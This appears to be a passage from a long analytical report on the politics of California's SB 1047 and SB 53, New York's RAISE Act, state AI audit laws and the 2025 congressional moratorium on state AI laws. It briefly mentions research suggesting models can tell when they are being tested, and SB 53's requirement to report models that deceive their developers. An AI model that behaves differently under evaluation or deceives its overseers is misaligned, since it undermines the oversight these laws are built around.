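He quoted at length from Garrison Lovely's writing in Jacobin, a socialist magazine. Lovely rejected the idea that people had to choose between AI's immediate harms and its speculative future dangers. In his view, trillion-dollar companies were trying to make models more powerful and profitable, while civil society groups were trying to make AI reflect values that often conflict with profit. "In short, it’s capitalism versus humanity," Lovely wrote. This argument gave socialists a reason to support safety rules even if they doubted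 that AI would ever escape human control.

Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, another socialist magazine, supported the bill in an article, *Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer*. He wrote that he used to dismiss most large claims about AI as hype, partly because they often came from people who had made similar claims about cryptocurrency, but that using the products had changed his mind. He thought many leftists enjoyed AI's mistakes because they did not want to believe that machines could do so much of what people do.

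Robinson shared most of the coalition's fears. Autonomous weapons alarmed him most, but he also mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks, fake pornography and stronger authoritarian governments. SB 1047 dealt with only two or three of these. For him, all these risks were connected because institutions outside public control were imposing them on everyone else.

The left-wing coverage was less independent of the AI safety movement than it looks. Lovely is an effective altruist, as Alexander acknowledged. He also wrote the Context report on the bill's unusual alliances and a sympathetic article in The Nation (2024), a progressive magazine. The Nation article, published on 15 August before the Assembly voted, rejected predictions that AI companies would leave the state. Lovely did persuade several left-wing editors to publish his case, which shows some openness, but much of the apparent shift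 is one reporter's work. Robinson's change of mind is better evidence that the argument could convince socialists outside the movement.

Some on the left are still hostile to AI safety advocates. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, accused Silicon Valley's elite of adopting effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Many readers still associate the movement mainly with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor convicted of fraud in 2023.

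### The absence of AI ethics groups

The coalition did not include the best-known AI ethics organisations. Neither the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, nor the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, appears among the supporters or opponents in the Judiciary Committee's analysis. The sponsors did not name either after the veto. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes standards for auditing AI systems, was probably the closest to an ethics group on the April list.

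They had several reasons to stay out of the debate over SB 1047. The bill dealt with none of their main concerns, and its sponsors included an organisation best known for a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. They also had other bills to work on that year, including several on deepfakes and automated decisions. Opposing SB 1047 would have put them on the same side as Google and Meta.

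Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo had cited AI ethics researchers against SB 1047, and no prominent ethics organisation publicly contradicted them, which hurt the bill's sponsors. Unions and women's groups could tell Newsom that people worried about present harms supported the bill, but they lacked the researchers' technical authority.

### The argument over a broad front

After the veto, supporters of SB 1047 disagreed about whether to make this loose coalition permanent. Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, which has close links to effective altruism, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should "join a popular front" for a single large bill. The bill would combine SB 1047 with rules on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors.

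Ball hoped these groups would not form a common front. He conceded that such a front "could even work", given the public's distrust of AI, but he feared the laws it would produce. Unions and ethics groups tend to favour regulating particular uses of AI, such as hiring, housing or health care. Ball thought this would lead to endless forms and impact assessments, and he pointed out that companies seeking state contracts in California already had to document their use of generative AI.

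He also thought that AI safety advocates would become "just another generic left-wing cause" if they allied themselves with groups that disliked the technology itself. He described the advocates as broadly pro-science and sceptical of heavy state intervention, and said they wanted AI to go well and had seen its importance early. He proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and predicted that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible. In October he told a Lawfare podcast that requiring companies to be open about their safety plans was a good idea.

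Alexander answered that coalition politics "doesn't require perfect agreement". He wrote that the United States and its European allies had worked with unsavoury socialists to defeat the Nazis and had remained capitalist democracies. He had little faith in Ball's smaller bills, because Wiener had already weakened SB 1047 and its opponents had ignored the concessions and kept predicting disaster. Borrowing a socialist slogan, he wrote, "That already was the compromise." He argued that safety advocates should compare what Ball's side and the socialists were offering and take the better deal.

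The comparison with the Second World War doesn't really answer Ball. The Allies agreed on their immediate aim, and nobody had to adopt Soviet economics to pursue it. Wiblin's omnibus bill would have made safety advocates campaign for rules on disinformation and employment that some of them thought harmful. Alexander's other point, about compromise, was stronger but overstated. The August amendments did not win over OpenAI, Google, Meta or the investors, though they turned Anthropic from a critic into a cautious supporter.

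### What happened to the two predictions

In 2025, Wiener returned with SB 53 rather than an omnibus bill. It mainly required frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, much as Ball had suggested. Newsom, who had opposed SB 1047, signed SB 53, although Alexander had doubted that a slightly weaker bill would win over some hidden group of opponents.

The supporters of SB 53 formed the sort of alliance that Ball had warned against. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill with the Secure AI Project, a newer safety group. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded support from "a large coalition of civil society, labor, AI safety groups", and from Anthropic. Unions and AI safety advocates had remained allies without broadening the bill.

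They also accepted changes to the bill that cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, although labour groups had more reason than anyone to want contractors covered. Ball was right that a narrower bill could succeed, but wrong that AI safety advocates would have to give up either their union allies or their moderation to pass one.

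A broad coalition can also extend beyond the left. *Good ideas aren't enough in AI policy* describes how, in 2025, opponents of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws gathered more than a hundred signatures from children's online safety groups. The essay credits the signatures and a legal analysis with turning Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, against a compromise she had nearly accepted. Probably few of the signatories were thinking about existential risk.

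Ball's worry looks better justified in the 2026 dispute over the federal draft bill that Lori Trahan had helped write. The draft offered new safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws, and Leicht, in *The Flood*, thought that safety groups should at least have found this a difficult choice. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the most prominent safety groups, instead ran advertisements against Trahan that did not discuss the draft's safety merits. The advertisements focused on preemption, which they linked to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

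A safety group could reasonably reject the draft because it valued existing state laws above an uncertain federal one. The advertisements are more troubling because they are evidence that joining a coalition can change what a group argues. A group that campaigns on whatever moves the most people can end up saying little about the danger it was founded to prevent. Voters will then have no particular reason to support it when that danger is the only issue.

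*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* also argues that advocates should keep to a single issue. It says AI safety already sounds left-wing to many people because it asks the government to regulate technology companies, and that every additional cause its advocates take up gives conservatives another excuse to dismiss them. It recommends finding champions in both parties and keeping quiet about other causes, though it admits this will be difficult for a community that loves to argue.

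In 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a broader base might be the only way for the AI safety movement to get what it wants. The movement began among researchers and philosophers, who would always be too few to win a political fight against the world's largest companies.

By then some organisations were already trying to build a mass movement on the left. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, divides people in AI politics into six camps. She separates AI safety, which wants binding rules for frontier developers and seeks champions in both parties, from AI ethics and from "AI populists", whose main objection is to who controls the technology. If she is right, AI safety is still distinct from the left, which Ball feared would absorb it, but a left-wing camp now wants many of the same laws.

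### The case from the populist left

On 14 November 2026, one of these populists posted *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) on LessWrong, a forum where many of the AI safety movement's ideas began. The post urged AI safety advocates to learn from the left. Its author had managed the general election campaign of Zohran Mamdani, the socialist mayor of New York, and now advised Guardrails Alliance, an election group partly funded by teachers' unions.

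The author argued that any rule that substantially reduced existential risk, such as a pause in developing frontier models or a ban on superintelligence, would cost AI companies a great deal of money. The companies would therefore fight it, and safety advocates should expect to treat them as opponents. The author made no exception for Anthropic, whose reputation as the responsible company might be "simply a hollow branding exercise". The author believed its stock market listing had given it the same motives as any other large corporation.

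The author concluded from this that the other campaigns against AI companies are part of the same fight. Laws against using AI to deny people health benefits, replace workers without compensation or put chatbots in schools would all reduce the companies' profits. The harms these laws address also weaken society's ability to withstand a catastrophe. The author argued that safety advocates should learn from labour and the populist left, which have long experience of fighting corporations, and adopt their message, which is popular.

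Much of what happened to SB 1047 in 2024 suggests that AI companies would not voluntarily accept serious liability. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all promised to test their models, but all three opposed the bill, which would have made them legally responsible for doing so. Andreessen Horowitz also fought it, even though most of the start-ups it backed were exempt.

A law can cost AI companies money without making anyone safer from a catastrophe. Keeping chatbots out of schools may be good for children, but it would not stop a model from helping somebody make a biological weapon. The argument that such harms weaken society is too vague to help anyone choose between laws, because it could apply to almost any social problem. Safety advocates who judged bills by how much they hurt AI companies might use their influence on bills that do little to prevent a catastrophe.

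The treatment of Anthropic is also too simple. Anthropic's support for SB 53 helped Newsom answer the claim that no serious developer could live with regulation, and Elon Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 had served a similar purpose. A movement that treated every company as an enemy would lose such allies. But Anthropic had been least comfortable with the parts of SB 1047 that let the state act before any harm occurred. A pause or a ban would depend on that power, so a company that is a useful ally on a transparency law can still oppose anything much stricter.

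The populist approach relies on threats more than the sponsors of SB 1047 did. In October 2026 a related organisation, Guardrails Action, and several progressive groups sent candidates a list of AI demands. They warned that politicians who refused to commit to safety rules would face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Nobody could have made that threat convincingly to Newsom in 2024, when the bill's most powerful allies had joined late and cared more about other issues.

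Lovely, by then a prominent voice in this debate, responded to the fear of polarisation in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, posted as garrison (2026). He argued that a popular position makes politicians who adopt it look better, and that their support does not make it less popular. When left-wing senator Bernie Sanders criticised a company's surveillance cameras, many conservatives replied that they disliked him but agreed with him. Trump had also retreated on tariffs under intensely partisan criticism, because the policy was unpopular.

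These examples show that partisan pressure can work in the short term. They are less reassuring about the longer term, after voters have heard their own party's leaders argue against a policy for several years. Republican and Democratic voters once held fairly similar views on climate change, but they diverged after their parties did. Lovely's advice allows for this risk, since he also wanted donors to fund right-wing groups concerned about AI. But conservative groups may be slow to accept help from a movement that describes its cause as part of the left's long fight against corporate power.

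## Governor Newsom's veto and the state laws that followed

By September 2024 SB 1047 had the support of the legislature, most of the public and a growing list of unions, but it still needed Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. Although the bill's opponents had lost every recorded vote, they now had to persuade only Newsom. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and the California legislature has not done it in more than four decades. SB 1047 had reached two-thirds in the Senate but fell six votes short of that in the Assembly. Public opinion put little pressure on Newsom, who could not run for a third term.

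When reporters asked Newsom about the bill in May, he equivocated, according to KQED, and said lawmakers had to respond to calls for regulation without overdoing it. In September he warned that the bill could "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to MarTech's *Newsom vetoes pioneering AI safety legislation*. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had stood backstage at a conference while two AI experts argued over whether he should sign. He said the decision on a bill like this one could depend on "who the last person on the call was".

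### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. He wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, and to change as the technology did.

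In the same message, he rejected much of the opposition's case. He agreed with Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He also thought a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially while Congress did nothing. OpenAI and the House Democrats had centred their letters on the opposite argument.

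Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he added that he would have welcomed these comments from the governor's staff while the bill could still be amended.

### Whether anyone wanted rules for smaller models

Scott Alexander doubted on Astral Codex Ten that anyone held the view Newsom had expressed about smaller models. He wrote that opponents had worried the bill would reach small developers and had demanded guarantees that it would not, which supporters gladly gave. His account of the campaign is accurate. Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, complained mainly that the bill would regulate start-ups.

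One of Alexander's sources offered a kinder interpretation, that Newsom wanted to regulate applications instead of models. Under this approach, a company that adapted an OpenAI model for legal work would bear most of the responsibility for safety. Ro Khanna and many AI ethics advocates supported this position, and Newsom had just signed more than a dozen bills on particular uses and known risks. Alexander replied that it made no sense for the dangers SB 1047 addressed, because a terrorist group that adapted a model would not comply with California regulations, so a state could realistically regulate only the original developer.

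Newsom had stronger grounds for distrusting computing power as a measure of danger. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen since the veto. Developers were also getting better results by having models use more computing while answering a question, which a threshold based on training does not count. But SB 1047 had allowed for some of this by letting a state agency change its computing thresholds starting in 2027.

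SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is open to the same objections. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it regulates small developers even less. Its requirements don't depend on whether anyone has put a model to a high-risk use. It is also harder to update, because the state's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

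Newsom probably disliked the combination of a crude threshold and heavy duties. A rule that catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones does little damage if it only makes companies publish documents. Those errors matter much more if the state can block a release or sue for damages. This interpretation fits his words about "stringent standards" and his later signature, though he never put it that way.

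### What the record shows about lobbying

Supporters of the bill said Newsom had simply given in to rich donors, and they named Ron Conway most often. The Los Angeles Times listed him among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to defeat the 2021 campaign to recall Newsom. Alexander put Conway's donation at $200,000 and wrote that he had helped organise the industry against the recall. Capitol Weekly, which covers politics in Sacramento, ranked Conway 80th on a list of influential people and described him as someone Newsom listens to "on all things tech", but said it did not know what effect he might have on AI bills.

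The evidence about what Conway did is thinner. Alexander wrote that he "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047. Transformer wrote that he "reportedly lobbied hard" and had seemingly threatened to ruin Wiener's career. Neither described a conversation between Conway and the governor. Alexander also guessed that "something vaguely similar" applied to Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan.

Other lobbying is better documented. The NVCA letter asking for a veto is dated three days after the bill reached Newsom's desk, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that venture capital firms had hired lobbyists and that Zoe Lofgren had personally lobbied lawmakers. Newsom also has well-known friendships in the industry. Google's founders attended his wedding, and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff is godfather to his oldest child. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, called Newsom "enamored" with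 technology.

This shows that the industry had access to Newsom, but it doesn't establish a motive for the veto. The recall donations came three years before the bill, and Newsom sometimes went against the same industry. In 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and Meta. Todd O'Boyle of that group told the Los Angeles Times that the industry wished Newsom had decided differently on plenty of issues.

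Transformer also blamed Newsom's presidential ambitions, arguing that he could not risk alienating such donors. But he had the same ambitions and many of the same donors when he signed SB 53 in 2025. Money may explain why he listened so closely to the objections to SB 1047, but it can't explain why he signed the later bill unless the donors also objected to it less.

### The expert working group

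On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would study how California should regulate frontier models. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment. Li was the contentious choice because she had opposed the bill while running an AI start-up, as Fortune (2024) noted. Alexander compared Newsom's promise of better rules to O. J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer.

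The group turned out to be more balanced than that. Its writers included Deborah Raji, whose work Lofgren and Anna Eshoo had cited against SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, and Ion Stoica, who had opposed it, reviewed the draft the group released in March 2025. The group published its final report on 17 June.

Bommasani and colleagues undermined the claim that AI catastrophes were too hypothetical to regulate, though they did not take a position on any bill. They argued that evidence includes simulations, testing and historical comparison as well as harm that has already happened. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They also drew lessons from tobacco and oil companies, which had known about the dangers of their products before the public did. They stressed that AI companies might not behave the same way,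 but concluded that governments should not rely only on what an industry chooses to disclose.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one evaluation, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. New research also suggested that models could often tell when they were being tested. Experts still disagreed widely about when society-wide harm might occur, with estimates ranging from months to decades.

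The group summed up its advice as "trust but verify". It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate their models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that developers report serious incidents. None of its eight principles called for a duty of care or for state power to block a release. Wiener could revive most of SB 1047's disclosure provisions with the approval of the governor's own experts.

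### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and he said in February that he was "closely monitoring" the working group, according to Tech Policy Press. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He signed it six days after it reached him, compared with the almost three weeks he took over SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
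| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, plus some fine-tuned models | More than 10^26 operations; fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, in redacted form | Write, follow and publish, with redactions allowed |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care | None |
| Before release | Assess the model; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | Publish a report summarising any assessments |
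| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
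| New state board | Yes | No |

*What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, highlighted SB 53's most important difference from SB 1047, saying that the new bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and noted that it set no particular safety standards. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, and then do what it said it would.

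This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague plan is hard to violate. Publication is supposed to correct for that by letting researchers, journalists and customers compare companies' plans. The main uncertainty about the law is whether embarrassment over a weak plan can restrain a company in a race with its rivals.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised SB 1047's required safeguards as mostly having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That also describes SB 53 almost perfectly, which would make the two bills closer than the table suggests, but it leaves out the parts of SB 1047 that companies fought hardest. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

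SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in a few respects. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. They must also report when a model deceives them, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The state can fine a company for failing to publish or follow its plan even if nobody has been hurt, whereas SB 1047's civil penalties would have required harm or an imminent threat.

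### Who moved between the two bills

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), which prepares bill summaries for senators, listed SB 53's supporters and opponents as of 9 September. The table combines these lists with the committee's lists and public statements.

| Actor | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom | Vetoed it | Signed it |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Co-led the report behind it and welcomed the law |
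| Anthropic | Cautiously for | For |
| Google, Meta and OpenAI | Against | Not listed as opponents |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and NVCA | Against | Not listed as opponents |
| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Against | Against unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Against | Against |
| Encode and Economic Security California Action | Sponsors | Sponsors |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | Not listed |
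| State labour federation, SEIU and Iron Workers | For | For |
| SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women | For | Not listed |

These lists can be out of date. Anthropic is missing from the Senate office's list, although KQED reported that it had announced its support the day before, the first large AI company to do so. Companies can also oppose a bill quietly through their trade associations, so Google, Meta and OpenAI may have had objections even though they are not listed. Their absence does show that they saw less need to fight in public.

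Li's change is the most striking among individuals. In a joint statement released with *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), she and her two co-leaders wrote that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Their measured praise is reasonable because the law did more for disclosure than for outside verification.

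The coalition supporting the bill lost most of its celebrity backers but gained the California Democratic Party, the University of California and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology. By endorsing the bill, the state party gave Democratic legislators a cue that the national party had not given them on SB 1047.

### How the legislature voted on SB 53

SB 53 began with much more Republican support than SB 1047 ever had. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to none on 28 May 2025. All ten Republican senators voted for it, including their leader, Brian Jones, who had not voted when SB 1047 came before the Appropriations Committee. The three senators who did not vote were Democrats.

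But the senators were voting on a smaller bill, which dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener added the safety plans and incident reports in the Assembly, after the working group had finished, and opposition appeared soon afterwards. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed the expanded bill on 12 September by 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 29 to 8. The Senate office gave the Assembly vote as 45 to 7, probably because members added votes after the first announcement, as seems to have happened with SB 1047.

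Those totals aren't broken down by party, but they are close to a party-line result. The Assembly had 60 Democrats and 20 Republicans, and 21 members voted no or did not vote. In the Senate, at least eight members who had voted for the bill in May or missed that vote now opposed it. Wiener's office again called the result bipartisan, which was accurate in May but is doubtful for September without the members' names.

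The clearer change was probably among Democrats, sixteen of whom had voted against SB 1047 in the Assembly or not voted. If the 59 votes for SB 53 came mainly from Democrats, nearly all of those doubts had disappeared.

### Why Newsom signed

Three things had changed by September 2025. The bill was weaker, fewer powerful people opposed it, and national politics had shifted.

The weaker bill probably mattered most. Wiener dropped the duty of care, the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the state board, which were most of what the companies and investors had attacked. During the session, according to the Assembly committee, he also removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered.

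Concessions had not been enough to save SB 1047, however. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told KQED that the version Newsom received was already substantially weaker than the original. The 2024 amendments reduced developers' liability but did not remove it, while SB 53 included none. That difference may matter more than any number of smaller changes to a company deciding how hard to fight a bill.

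The opposition was smaller largely because the bill was weaker, so it is not really a separate cause. Wiener's negotiations helped too. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported in late August that he was bargaining with technology companies and groups that opposed the bill while trying to persuade the governor. He later thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", help he said he had not received in 2024. A governor who has helped shape a bill has less reason to veto it. Still, eight business associations remained on the Senate office's list of opponents, about as many as had opposed SB 1047 at its first committee hearing. But SB 53 avoided the later stage of the 2024 campaign, when famous investors, AI companies and members of Congress joined the opposition.

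National politics gave Newsom a reason to sign an AI safety law. In his veto message, he had pointed to the safety guidance that federal officials were preparing under Joe Biden. By 2025, Donald Trump had repealed Biden's executive order on AI, and Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) justified SB 53 partly by the lack of national safety standards. He also partly accommodated OpenAI's argument for federal rules. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with suitable federal rules on incident reporting, and he asked legislators to align the rest of the law with any national standards that were at least as strong.

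The importance of Trump's election is easy to overstate. Newsom had already written in 2024 that California might have to act alone, so the election did not change his mind on that point. Opposing Trump would also have been just as good a reason to sign a stronger bill. New York provides a partial test, because its Democratic governor had to decide on a stronger bill in the same political climate.

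### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had introduced it. As passed, it resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those are almost the same as the maximums SB 1047 would have set for a model at its cost threshold.

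Governor Kathy Hochul waited until nearly the end of the year while the technology industry lobbied against the bill. She then proposed replacing nearly all of it with a version of California's law. Legislators resisted, and she signed the act on 19 December on the condition that they amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and based the definition of a large developer on SB 53's. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported the amended act, as did Anthropic.

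Hochul signed New York's bill eight days after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but she still demanded roughly what Newsom had accepted. This suggests that anger at Washington was not enough to make a Democratic governor accept something like SB 1047, and it strengthens the case that the content of the bills decided the outcome. Two governors are a small sample, though, and Hochul already knew what Newsom had chosen.

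Her proposal also shows a drawback of passing a weak law first. Supporters could offer SB 53 to other states as a model, but a cautious governor could also cite it as a reason to go no further. New York's legislators did get some improvements. Developers there must report serious incidents within 72 hours, the deadline SB 1047 would have set, and must describe their safety measures "in detail". The amended act also created a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee compliance.

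### Audits in Illinois and California

Outside audits were the next part of SB 1047 to return. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that Illinois legislators were considering a bill with annual third-party audits. The state's SB 315 became law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years later than under SB 1047.

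California was more cautious. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal mainly with who may audit AI systems. Under SB 813 the state's Government Operations Agency will approve and supervise "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to assess AI risks, and it has until January 2028 to write the criteria. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors, who must be independent of the companies they examine. SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models would have sat inside the same agency and set standards for audits. Newsom has therefore accepted part of the board's job, but without SB 1047's general requirement that developers hire an auditor.

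The audit laws cast some doubt on the conclusion from SB 53 and RAISE that only weak bills can pass. Illinois now requires audits, which Wiener had to give up twice. One likely reason is that audits are easier to defend once developers must publish safety plans, because an auditor can then check whether a developer is following its plan. Another is that an audit costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue and does not by itself make the company pay for a catastrophe.

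All of these laws come from states where Democrats hold the governorship and both houses of the legislature, so none of them needed Republican votes. Even so, none includes the SB 1047 provisions that would have let the state stop a release or make a developer pay for failing to take reasonable care. New York's legislators came closest when they passed a ban on dangerous releases, but they gave it up in negotiations with the Democratic governor.

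## Republicans in Congress and the fight over state AI laws

The states that had passed frontier AI laws by late 2026 were all under Democratic control. In May 2025 House Republicans tried to make such laws unenforceable for ten years. Other Republicans helped defeat the plan. Their opposition gave supporters of state AI laws the organised conservative allies that SB 1047 had lacked. Most of these allies wanted to protect children, artists and the powers of the states. Only a few congressional Republicans have since backed federal rules for frontier models.

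### From the House bill to the Senate vote

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the ban, usually called the moratorium, into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Donald Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. The text exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

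The moratorium applied to much more than frontier models. It threatened state laws on deepfakes and hiring software, as well as SB 53, which was still before the California legislature. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, was probably at risk too. Republican states had passed many such laws, so the moratorium would also have affected them, although its supporters complained mostly about California.

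Republican leaders used a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. But the Byrd rule keeps provisions out of budget bills if they have no real effect on federal spending or revenue. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, tied the moratorium to broadband money in early June to satisfy the rule. States would have had to comply with the moratorium to get grants from a popular federal programme for extending internet access.

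That gave Republican senators another reason to object. Some already thought their states had valuable AI rules, and now they also worried about losing the grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. It cut the moratorium to five years for states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal money for AI infrastructure, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. It also exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups feared that companies would use this condition to attack the laws the compromise was supposed to exempt.

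Blackburn dropped the deal the next day. She, Republican Susan Collins, and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey then offered an amendment to remove the whole provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Later that day the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House approved the Senate's version 218 to 214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy.

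### Why some Republicans opposed the moratorium

Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the bill in May. In early June she admitted that she had not known it contained the moratorium and said she would have voted no if she had. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. She also argued that restricting the states was dangerous because nobody knew what AI could do within ten years.

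Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, promised to work with Democrats to remove the provision. He said states should be free to try different approaches, and he worried about AI's effect on workers. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon campaigned against the moratorium on his podcast, portraying it as a gift to technology companies that conservatives had no reason to trust.

Blackburn summarized the conservative case in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, warning that large technology companies could continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The "creators" included Nashville's musicians, and by "conservatives" she meant people who believed that technology companies suppressed their views.

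Republican governors also objected. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led a group of 17, well over half of the party's governors, who asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. They supported the rest of the budget bill but wanted to keep their states' AI laws. News From The States' *Senate votes 99-1 remove AI moratorium megabill* described the provision as steadily losing support among state officials, lawmakers and advocacy groups.

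The table compares these reasons with the ones people gave for supporting SB 1047.

| Reason | Republicans against the moratorium | Supporters of SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| States' rights | Greene, Hawley, the governors | Scott Wiener, mainly because Congress had not acted |
| Children | Blackburn, the governors | ParentsTogether Action |
| Artists | Blackburn | SAG-AFTRA and other entertainment figures |
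| Distrust of large technology companies | Blackburn, Hawley, Bannon | Economic Security California Action and left-wing magazines |
| Suppression of conservative views | Blackburn | None |
| Catastrophe | Greene, in general terms | The three sponsors |

The two lists overlap more than you would expect from the politics of the people on them. But SB 1047 was mainly about catastrophe, which most Republicans hardly mentioned in 2025. They had little reason to, because the provision also threatened laws their voters already knew and liked.

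The parties had also partly exchanged arguments about federal power. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren, Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats wanted the federal government to make the rules, while Wiener defended the state's right to act. Now Cruz argued for national rules, and Republican governors defended the states' right to make their own. States' rights include the right not to regulate AI, so someone could oppose the moratorium on this ground and still have voted against SB 1047.

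### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 members who usually voted with the Democrats. If all 47 opposed the moratorium, Blackburn needed only four Republicans to reach a majority of 51. She, Collins and Hawley were three of them. The moratorium could have failed with about 49 Republicans still in favour.

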